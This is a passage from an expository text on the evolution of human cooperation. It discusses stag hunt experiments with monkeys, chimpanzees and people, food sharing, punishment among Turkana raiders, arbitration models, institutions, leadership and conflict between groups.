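The species seem to behave more alike when humans get as little explanation as other animals. Brosnan, Parrish and colleagues (2011), in *Comparative Economics*, had pairs of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and students choose between two tokens, stag and hare, without explaining the payoffs. If both players chose stag, each got four units of food or money. A player who chose hare always got one unit, and a player who chose stag when the partner chose hare got nothing.

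One of six capuchin pairs, two of 14 chimpanzee pairs and five of 26 human pairs favoured stag. Both successful chimpanzee pairs came from a small group with long experience of cognitive tests. Ten human pairs settled on hare, which earned each person a quarter of what they would have earned if both had chosen stag. Stag earns more than hare on average if the partner is more than 25 per cent likely to choose it too, so the risk was quite small. But eight human pairs never chose stag together, and so never learned how much it paid. The experiment therefore tested exploration and learning as well as trust.

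Brosnan, Wilson and Beran (2012), in *Old World Monkeys are More Similar to Humans Than New World Monkeys*, used a computer version of the stag hunt to vary whether players could see a partner's choice before making their own. Capuchins and rhesus monkeys both learned to choose stag when they could see the partner's choice first. When choices stayed hidden until both players had chosen, capuchins usually failed, but some rhesus pairs succeeded, including both pairs that started with hidden choices.

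Twenty-seven human pairs played the version with hidden choices side by side and were free to talk. All 22 pairs that discussed the game settled on stag, and the other five all settled on hare. The researchers didn't decide which pairs would discuss it, so those that did may also have been more curious or alert. In a separate version, anonymous players read instructions but couldn't talk. Four of 29 pairs chose stag together at least 80 per cent of the time when choices were hidden, compared with ten of 30 when players could see a partner's choice. Players who could talk earned more than anonymous players whose choices were hidden, but by the end of the game they earned about the same as those who could see a partner's choice. Talking seems to have substituted for seeing what the partner did.

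Other results suggest that shared intentionality isn't necessary for coordination. *Chimpanzees, bonobos and children successfully coordinate in conflict situations* (Sánchez-Amaro, Duguid and colleagues, 2017) found that all three species coordinated successfully in a snowdrift game. *Anything for a cheerio* (2021) reports that capuchins consistently coordinated on stag even when the payoffs were unequal. These results count against the idea that other primates can't solve coordination problems, but they don't contradict the narrower claim that humans have a special way of solving them when the risk is high and partners can't see each other. The comparison by Duguid and colleagues is the most direct evidence for that claim.

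### Tolerance and the division of food

Chimpanzees often have more trouble sharing food than getting it. In 2006 Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello gave pairs of chimpanzees a platform of food that moved only if both pulled on a rope. When each had a separate pile, they often succeeded. When all the food was in one pile, the dominant animal often took it, and the other became less willing to pull. Pairs that had shared food peacefully in an earlier test cooperated much more successfully. In a later study, three-year-old children worked together readily with either arrangement.

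The chimpanzees evidently understood the task, because their success depended on who their partner was. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that early humans naturally differed in tolerance, and that selection favoured those who let others eat beside them because they did better at shared carcasses. Evidence from bonobos fits this idea, since they are more tolerant around food than chimpanzees and cooperate more to get food that one animal could monopolise.

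Children also seem to think that working together gives both partners a claim to the food. Three-year-olds divided rewards more equally if they had earned them together than if they had worked separately or done nothing. Chimpanzees seldom let a partner take food, however they had obtained it.

Wild chimpanzees hunt in groups, partly because one chimpanzee can't keep a whole monkey carcass from the others. But they do little to exclude free-riders. At Taï, 83 per cent of bystanders get some meat, and at Gombe in Tanzania bystanders get more than the hunters who didn't make the catch. The first chimpanzee to give chase is not the most likely to catch the monkey, so each has a reason to wait for another to start. Tomasello and colleagues recognise this as a snowdrift game.

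Ian Gilby, who studies chimpanzee hunting, thinks by-product benefits may be enough to explain why males hunt together. Each male hunts for himself but is more likely to succeed when others hunt too. He gives up little by joining, because the fruit will still be there if the hunt fails. Tomasello and colleagues reply that he also gives up time, energy and safety. Those losses may make group hunting a stag hunt, but only if a male would do better by not hunting when nobody else hunts. Gilby has found that hunts are more likely when particular males are present to start them, so the payoffs may differ from one male to another.

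### Whale hunters at Lamalera

In 2002 Michael Alvard and David Nolin studied whale hunters at Lamalera in Indonesia, who can also fish alone. Tomasello and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some foragers still face a stag hunt. Whale hunting gives each participant more food than fishing alone but is riskier, and norms for sharing the catch seem to help people coordinate very successfully.

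A simple example shows why these norms matter. Suppose ten people catch a whale worth 100 units of food, and each could have caught 6 by fishing alone. If they share equally, each gets 10 and has a reason to go again. But if one person keeps 55, the other nine get 5 each and would do better to fish alone. If people who stayed behind also got equal shares, anyone the crew didn't need could catch 6 units alone and still claim a share of the whale.

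How the catch is divided therefore helps determine which game the hunters are playing. Lamalera is evidence that real hunting can have the payoffs of a stag hunt, but its hunters already have the kind of norms that appear in the second step of the hypothesis, so it can't show what kept hunting parties together before such norms existed.

Sharing meat may be a dilemma even if hunting isn't, because whoever has the meat loses what he gives away. UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Anthropologists Study the Genesis of Reciprocity in Food Sharing* describes how Adrian Jaeggi and Michael Gurven pooled studies of food sharing in humans and other primates. They found that reciprocity, kinship and tolerated scrounging (letting others take food) were about equally important. Humans tend to exchange food for food, which protects them when their own hunting fails, while other primates more often exchange it for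 grooming or support in fights.

Tomasello and colleagues can reply that a large carcass is hard to defend and that greedy people lose their partners. This explains well why hunters share at the site of a kill, where they are hungry and will need each other again. It is a weaker explanation of why foragers share large catches back at camp with people who took no part in the hunt. Reciprocity and kinship probably explain much of that sharing, so a stag hunt is at best a partial model of how foragers obtain and share food.

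### When people decide together

Joint decisions might also help people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Angus and Newton, whose simulations appeared in the previous section, call such decisions collaboration, to distinguish them from cooperation, which is a move in the game. A short calculation explains why collaboration led to cooperation on sparse networks, where people have few neighbours, but not on dense ones. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 for each neighbour, someone with d neighbours who starts cooperating together with m of them changes his payoff by

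3m − d.

He should therefore agree only if at least a third of his neighbours join him. Since at most five people can decide together, m is never more than 4, and nobody with more than 12 neighbours would ever agree.

People in the model don't have to keep their agreements. When Angus and Newton stopped all joint decisions for 1,000 periods, cooperation quickly fell to zero, but it soon recovered when joint decisions resumed. The model doesn't include the lasting commitment to a joint goal that Tomasello and colleagues describe, which would presumably make cooperation more stable. Its results fit experiments in which people cooperate much more if they can talk before playing a dilemma.

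The ability to act jointly may have evolved mainly for games in which cooperation is easier than in the prisoner's dilemma. Angus and Newton report that Hannes Rusch compared two-player games and found the prisoner's dilemma the least favourable to collaboration, though collaboration could still evolve when up to 40 per cent of interactions were prisoner's dilemmas. People who learned to decide together in hunts could then have used the same ability in prisoner's dilemmas.

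### Trust without careful reasoning

Hunters who can't talk beforehand need some other reason to expect a partner to come. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, propose that people may coordinate better if they reason less thoroughly. They first change the payoffs, on the grounds that people who care about their reputation would rather be cheated than cheat. Mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, cooperating alone less than 0, and defecting alone least of all.

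They then compare two kinds of player. A fully rational player works out the average payoff of each move. A "procedurally rational" player imagines trying each move once and chooses whichever turned out better. Suppose he thinks his partner will cooperate with probability x. He chooses cooperation if he imagines a cooperative partner when he tries it, which has probability x. He also chooses it if he imagines being cheated when he cooperates and cheating when he defects, because cheating is worse. This has probability x(1 − x), so his total chance of cooperating is

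x + x(1 − x) = x(2 − x).

This is greater than x unless x is 0 or 1. If x is 20 per cent, for example, he cooperates 36 per cent of the time. If both players reason this way and know it, each should expect more cooperation than before, and their expectations rise until both cooperate. Two fully rational players can instead both end up defecting. This happens, for example, when cooperating alone is worth −1, defecting alone is worth −1.5, and each starts out thinking the other less than about 29 per cent likely to cooperate.

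In the simulations, players who imagined each move once could take over a fully rational population over most of the range of payoffs, and fully rational newcomers could never take over theirs. But this result depends on the changed payoffs. In an ordinary stag hunt, being cheated is the worst outcome, so the player cooperates only if he imagines a cooperative partner. His chance of cooperating equals x, his chance of imagining such a partner, and expectations don't tend to rise. The model therefore shows how a strong dislike of cheating could help people coordinate, but it doesn't explain where that dislike came from.

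### Evidence from the past and from children

Archaeologists can learn which animals people ate and sometimes where they carried the carcasses, but rarely how much a hunter could have caught alone or how a party divided its catch. A pile of bones from large animals could come from hunts that fit the stag hunt model, from hunts with free-riders or from skilled individual hunters. Tomasello and colleagues admit that this makes their account speculative.

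Living foragers are an uncertain guide too. Kristen Hawkes, an anthropologist, points out that people in the dry African tropics often hunt large animals alone. Tomasello and colleagues answer that bows and other projectile weapons made this possible, and that earlier hunters would have needed partners. This is plausible, but it means that living foragers may tell us little about the period when the first step happened. Hawkes adds that the bones and marrow left at an old carcass can't escape, so scavenging them need not have been a stag hunt. Sterelny favors the hypothesis of a more aggressive kind of scavenging, in which a noisy group throws stones to drive a leopard from its kill. This would have brought large gains without much planning or division of roles.

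Hawkes also asks why babies show signs of shared intentionality years before they can forage. She favours Sarah Hrdy's explanation that human mothers relied on other people for help with childcare, so babies who were good at engaging these helpers would have received more care. In 2012 Tomasello and colleagues replied that many adult abilities start developing in childhood, but Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera later called that reply inadequate.

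They now combine the two explanations. Mothers with help could forage more productively and share the food with their helpers, so shared childcare and joint foraging would have supported each other. Abilities that first helped babies get attention could then have become useful to adults, and abilities that helped adults forage could have started to appear earlier in life. The combined explanation fits the age at which children develop these abilities better than the original hypothesis did, and it makes joint foraging only one of two original causes.

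### Duties that don't need everyone

Even if early hunting was a stag hunt, many later forms of cooperation are not. An academic committee can often finish its work when one member does nothing. That member may still have a duty to do his share, but not because the work would fail without him. Philosophers and psychologists may overlook such duties if they treat the stag hunt as the model for all cooperation.

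Tomasello and colleagues can explain some of these duties through the second step, in which people extended the expectations of a small party to their whole group. Someone who neglects a shared task may lose the trust of people he needs elsewhere, even if the task succeeds without him. But this requires other people to notice and care, which becomes less likely as groups grow, so it explains why people do their share in a small band better than why they do so among thousands of strangers.

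## From small bands to large societies

If a hunt needs everyone, each hunter has a reason to turn up. Hume saw how much this kind of cooperation depends on the size of the group. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each can easily find out what the other intends, and each knows that the work will stop if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners would struggle to agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest.

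Cooperation is harder in large groups even if everybody is willing. Suppose each owner turns up 99 per cent of the time and the work fails if anyone is missing. Two owners succeed 98 per cent of the time (0.99²), but a thousand succeed only about 0.004 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). For a thousand owners to succeed as often as two, each could miss work only about once in 50,000 times.

Most large projects can survive a few absences. If 950 workers were enough, the thousand owners would almost never fail, but one more absence would hardly ever matter, so each owner would have a reason to stay at home. He would also have a reason to do so if every day's digging helped a little, because he would have to share what he added with 999 others.

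Supervision can help with both problems. If a foreman notices each absence and finds a substitute who is also 99 per cent reliable, a place stays empty only once in 10,000 times. Even a job that needs all thousand workers then succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Hume's solution was government. He thought magistrates had an immediate interest in their subjects' good and could make people take part, and that this was how societies came to have bridges and harbours. But many societies have organised hundreds of people without magistrates.

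### Who pays for enforcement

Suppose each of a hundred people can give up 1 to produce 3, which all hundred share equally. A contributor gets back only 0.03 from his own contribution, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Now suppose some people contribute and also fine everyone who doesn't. Each fine takes 0.02 from the free-rider and 0.01 from the enforcer.

| One person's choice | The other 99 contribute and fine | The other 99 do neither |
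| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute and fine | 2 | −1.96 |
| Do neither | 0.99 | 0 |

Each person now does best by doing what the others do, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt. If the other 99 are split between these two strategies, contributing and fining is the better choice as long as at least 66 of them do it. The group now has to get that many enforcers at the same time.

The table leaves out people who contribute but let others do the fining, which researchers call second-order free-riding. If two members forget to contribute in each round, every enforcer spends 0.02 on fining them, and someone who never fines anyone saves that amount. Such people can therefore spread, and once fewer than 49 enforcers remain, members earn more by not contributing. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, describes how second-order free-riding can lead a population back to non-cooperation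 even though punishment had made cooperation worthwhile for everyone.

Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, looked for an answer among the Turkana, one of the Kenyan herding peoples mentioned earlier, who number about a million and rely on informal punishment. Turkana men raid neighbouring peoples for cattle, and each man has about a 1 per cent chance of dying on a raid. According to *ASU anthropologist explores warfare as a form of cooperation*, her university's report on the fieldwork, war parties average 300 men, many of them strangers to each other. If a man deserts or hangs back, his age-mates (men born within a few years of him) may beat or fine him.

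Mathew told people stories about a warrior who saw another man act like a coward, and varied what the warrior did next. People disapproved of the warrior much more if he did nothing than if he punished the coward appropriately. They disapproved even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to call a punishment wrong if he had consulted nobody or didn't belong to the group responsible for punishing.

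These attitudes could solve the problem, because even mild disapproval may be enough to keep people punishing free-riders. In the example above, a penalty of just over 0.02 per round would persuade a contributor to join in the fining, whereas persuading a free-rider to contribute takes 0.97. But Mathew heard of no case in which anyone had directly punished a man for failing to punish, so her evidence is about what people say they would think and do. Turkana raiders also have private reasons to fight. The review *Intergroup conflict* cites other work by Mathew showing that people build raiding coalitions by promising reluctant men an attractive share of the spoils.

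The Turkana show that people can organise large raids without a state, but they may not be typical of small-scale societies. *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies* reports cross-cultural experiments in which people in larger, more complex societies punished on behalf of third parties significantly more than people in small-scale ones did. Willingness to punish may have helped those societies grow, or people may have acquired it by living in them.

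### Judging who is at fault

Reciprocity depends on partners agreeing about what each has done. In *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, Boyd and Mathew (2021) study the effects of disagreement between partners. A man may believe he has returned a favour while his partner believes he hasn't. The partner then refuses to help, the first man takes this as an unprovoked insult, and the relationship breaks down.

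Boyd and Mathew add a third party to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both players start in good standing. A player who thinks his partner has wrongly defected asks an arbitrator whether it happened. If the arbitrator says yes, the partner makes amends by helping once without getting help in return. If the arbitrator says no, the accuser has to make amends instead. Even if the arbitrator is wrong, both players know who owes what, and they can return to full cooperation after one round.

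A little algebra shows how accurate the arbitrator must be if mistakes are rare. Let a be the chance that the arbitrator is right, with b and c as in the donation game. A player who overlooks a defection can expect b − c in the next round. If he complains and the arbitrator is right, he gets b without having to help, which is c more. If the arbitrator is wrong, he has to help and gets nothing back, which is b less. Complaining therefore pays if ac > (1 − a)b, or

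a > b/(b + c).

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the arbitrator must be right more than 75 per cent of the time, so tossing a coin to settle disputes would not work. Deliberate defection is harder to deter when mistakes are common. With a δ of 0.95, the arbitrator must be right about 80 per cent of the time to deter it, or about 90 per cent if half of all attempts to help go wrong.

Villagers could plausibly be right that often about people they see every day. Boyd and Mathew report that Ju/'hoansi foragers in Botswana settle quarrels over food by "group talking" until they reach a consensus, and that Fijian villagers discuss each other's conduct and motives while drinking kava. Other animals rarely have anything similar, which could explain why reciprocity seems rarer among them. *Third party arbitration and forgiving strategies increase cooperation* found that the players who earned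 the most in an experimental version of the game both used arbitration and forgave their partners.

The model assumes that neighbours watch each other and are willing to judge, so it can't explain how such communities began. Boyd and Mathew also couldn't test their strategy against every possible rival. The strategy has to reach a minimum frequency before it can spread among defectors, so getting started is again a stag hunt problem.

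Singh and Garfield (2022) studied justice among the Mentawai, who grow crops in Indonesia. IAST's *How do third parties help maintain cooperation?* (2023) summarises their findings on more than 400 offences, such as theft and adultery. Usually the offender's clan paid the victim's clan. If an offender refused to pay, only the victim ever punished him. But about three quarters of non-government mediators were third parties. Third parties therefore helped mainly by settling disputes, as in Boyd and Mathew's model.

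The two societies may differ because the offences are of different kinds. A coward endangers the whole war party, while a thief has a particular victim who wants compensation. Yet Mathew found that Turkana also expected clan members to punish adultery. She suggests this may be because clan members help pay for a man's marriage and so have their own interest in it.

### Changing the rules of the game

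Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (*Cooperation in large-scale human societies*, 2021) argue that people in large and small societies face the same two basic problems. In exchange, whoever hands something over first may get nothing back. In joint work, people can benefit without contributing. Both problems get harder as groups grow, and Powers and colleagues think people solved them by changing the rules.

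On their account, an institution consists of two linked games. In the political game, people argue, bargain and experiment until they settle on rules. In the economic game, they trade or work under those rules, which affect what each of them gains by cooperating. For example, a thousand meadow owners who have no reason to dig could agree to fine anyone who doesn't show up, which would give each of them a reason. If the rules are good enough, large-scale cooperation doesn't require anyone to make a lasting sacrifice.

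Medieval merchants used a system of private courts, known as the Law Merchant, to discourage cheating in trade between strangers. A cheated trader could register a complaint, and others could pay to find out whether a possible partner had any disputes against him. The courts had no state power to punish anyone, but a trader who cheated risked losing future partners. A single deal with a stranger therefore carried some of the incentives of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Credit agencies and ratings on auction websites serve a similar purpose today.

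Rules like these also make specialisation safer. A full-time potter depends on other people for food, so he needs to be confident that buyers will pay. In large societies, most people depend on exchange for nearly everything they need.

Foragers have political games too. When the Ache took up farming, for example, they voted in local meetings to turn shared fields into private ones. But larger societies have far more rules. Powers and colleagues compare the roughly 120 rules of the Kapauku, a small-scale society in New Guinea, with the 40,000 new laws that took effect in the United States in 2014 alone. The difference is enormous, even though an anthropologist's list of rules and a legislature's output are not the same kind of count.

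Sanctions also seem to vary with how people live. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* found that punishment through loss of reputation was associated with egalitarian societies that don't store food. The researchers had expected the opposite. This makes sense if people who share food every day can avoid a bad partner. Fines and other material penalties were more common where people stored food or relied on livestock, and so had property to lose.

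This account is weakest on the political game, in which people bargain over rules. A good rule also benefits people who took no part in making it, so each person would rather leave the bargaining to others. Taxes can pay for officials once a government exists, but someone has to collect the first tax before there is any revenue to pay them. The theory explains how rules sustain cooperation better than it explains why people make the effort to create them.

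### Bigger prizes and bigger groups

People also need a reason to form large groups. A stag hunt with many players shows how that reason depends on the resources available. Suppose each person can either get 2 units of food alone or join a hunt that succeeds only if every member does their part. If the hunt fails, its members get nothing. The table shows how much each share of the catch must be worth before joining is the better choice.

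| Hunters needed | Share needed if each of the others is 95% reliable | Share needed if each is 99.9% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 321 | 2.2 |

Richer resources can support larger-scale cooperation, but only up to a point if people are unreliable. No animal is big enough to give a hundred people 321 units each when one person can gather only 2. A large group has to make its members more reliable or organise the work so that it doesn't depend on all of them.

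The Plains Indians of North America seem to have moved between small bands and a larger society every year. According to Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, the Plains Indians spent most of the year in bands of about 50 people, whose leaders had little power. In summer, 20 or more bands came together to hunt buffalo. They then had a tribal chief, a council of band leaders and a men's society that acted as police. When the bands separated again, they no longer needed most of this organisation.

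### Leaders and followers

Sometimes a leader gives up nothing by leading. Price and Van Vugt give the example of two animals that are safer travelling together. If one cares which waterhole they visit and the other doesn't, the first can set off and the second will follow. But a war leader who fights in the front line takes risks that benefit everyone else. Price and Van Vugt propose that followers give such leaders prestige in return, meaning status that people give freely to someone useful. They contrast it with dominance, which people gain by threatening others.

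Followers give something up when they grant a leader prestige, because they defer to him, do him favours and share things with him. Suppose a leader gives up 20 to provide a benefit of 1 to each of 99 followers, and each follower gives back 0.3. The leader receives 29.7, and everyone is better off. But a follower who shows no respect keeps the 0.3. If fewer than 67 followers give back their 0.3, the leader receives less than he gives up and has no reason to keep providing the benefit. Price and Van Vugt therefore predict that followers will resent or exclude anyone who is disrespectful to a good leader.

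Repayment can take a long time. In a community of Tsimane, who hunt and farm in Bolivia, the most influential men didn't receive more shared food than others in the short term, but they were more likely to get help when their crops failed. This fits the theory, though people might also help them because they need these men to survive. Price and Van Vugt acknowledge that many evolutionary researchers doubt that reciprocity can explain cooperation in groups.

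How leaders behave depends partly on whether their followers can leave. Nomads can move away from a leader who bullies them. *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* follows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm in attributing the relative equality of some foraging societies to people joining forces against anyone who tries to dominate them. On the Northwest Coast of North America, however, foragers lived in settled villages of 500 to 800 people beside rivers full of salmon. Chiefs controlled access to the salmon, and followers had few other places to go. Price and Van Vugt report that slaves made up 7 to 15 per cent of a typical community.

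In the example of the leader and his followers, the leader can't take more than 1 from a follower who would lose only the benefit of 1 by leaving. If the follower would also lose 5 because he would have to give up his house and fishing place, the leader can take up to 6. If the leader took 6, the follower would be 5 worse off than if he had never had a leader, but he would still have no reason to leave, so his obedience alone doesn't show that he benefits.

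### Bargaining, group competition and coercion

Large societies could therefore have developed in at least three ways, which predict different things.

| Account | Why people follow the rules | Evidence that would favour it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated mutual benefit | The rules make cooperation worthwhile | Rules change soon after circumstances do, and those who obey and enforce them come out ahead |
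| Norms spread by competition between groups | People learn the norms of groups that have done well | Norms spread when the groups that hold them grow, win wars or attract imitators, even if following them is costly |
| Coercion | Powerful people punish disobedience | The rules favour the powerful, and most people would leave if they could |

The Ache vote is a fairly clear case of negotiation, and slavery on the Northwest Coast is a clear case of coercion. Kenyan herders are more willing to cooperate with people who share their norms, which is consistent with competition between groups but has other possible explanations.

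Powers and colleagues suggest studying the people who monitor and punish others. If they gain by doing so, self-interest and good rules may be enough. If they consistently lose, people must be learning to punish in a way that depends little on their own gain, and competition between groups could have spread the habit. Researchers could apply this test to the Turkana by measuring whether men who punish cowards later get more help, wives or cattle than men who don't. Mathew's stories suggest that the punishers would earn more approval, but they don't show whether that makes up for what they lose by punishing.

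Theorists who explain costly norms through group competition often assume that people copy the majority or those with high status. According to Powers and colleagues, formal models have generally failed to show that copying the majority helps cooperation spread, though the results are better for copying high-status people. They add that, in experiments, people respond strongly to their own payoffs. This makes negotiated rules a more plausible explanation, but most of those experiments were short and had small stakes compared with a cattle raid.

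The accounts can also be combined. Groups might each negotiate their own rules, and the groups with better rules might then outgrow the others. In 2021, Powers and colleagues knew of almost no models of such competition between sets of rules. Bargaining can turn into coercion when one side is much stronger. Their example is ancient Egypt, where despotic rulers shaped the rules in their own favour. A despotic state might defeat freer neighbours, so success in war doesn't show that a society's rules benefit most of its members.

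Hume doubted that government rests on consent. He thought most people would find it strange to be asked whether they had ever agreed to obey their rulers, and would say they were born to obey them. But people can benefit from rules they never chose. To distinguish mutual benefit from coercion, we need to know how people would live without those rules and whether they are free to leave.

### Cooperation between groups

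A society that keeps order among its own members may still be at war with its neighbours. Van Lange and Bergmann argue that people usually cooperate well as individuals but that cooperation between groups is fragile. Two individuals can more easily return each other's favours, feel empathy and feel safe enough to trust each other. Members of different groups often mistrust each other intuitively and so favour their own side, which gives the other side evidence for its own mistrust. If the groups also compete for the same things or feel threatened, mistrust can turn into hostility and even hatred.

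This problem gets worse as groups get larger. Suppose two groups of 100 herders agree to stop stealing each other's cattle, and each person is 99 per cent likely to keep the agreement for a year. The chance that all 200 keep it is only 13 per cent. A group that loses animals may not know whether one man acted alone or his whole group has broken the agreement, and the two sides may have no arbitrator they both trust. A truce is therefore more likely to last if each group punishes its own thieves.

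The Kenyan herders whom Handley and Mathew studied sometimes carry out deadly raids, but at other times they make peace, agreeing to share pasture and water and to leave each other's livestock alone. In five studies of 1,121 people from groups in real conflicts, *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* found that altruism towards individuals was distinct from parochialism, or favouring one's own group over others, so people who are kind to individuals may still lack goodwill towards a rival group. People also showed more parochialism towards some groups than others, which suggests that hostility to one group needn't extend to all outsiders.

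Van Lange and Bergmann suggest using the strengths of one-to-one relationships to improve relations between groups. A herder with a friend in another group may well be slower to blame that group when his cattle disappear. But his friend can't promise that nobody else in the group will steal them, so a lasting peace also needs rules that both groups are willing to enforce.
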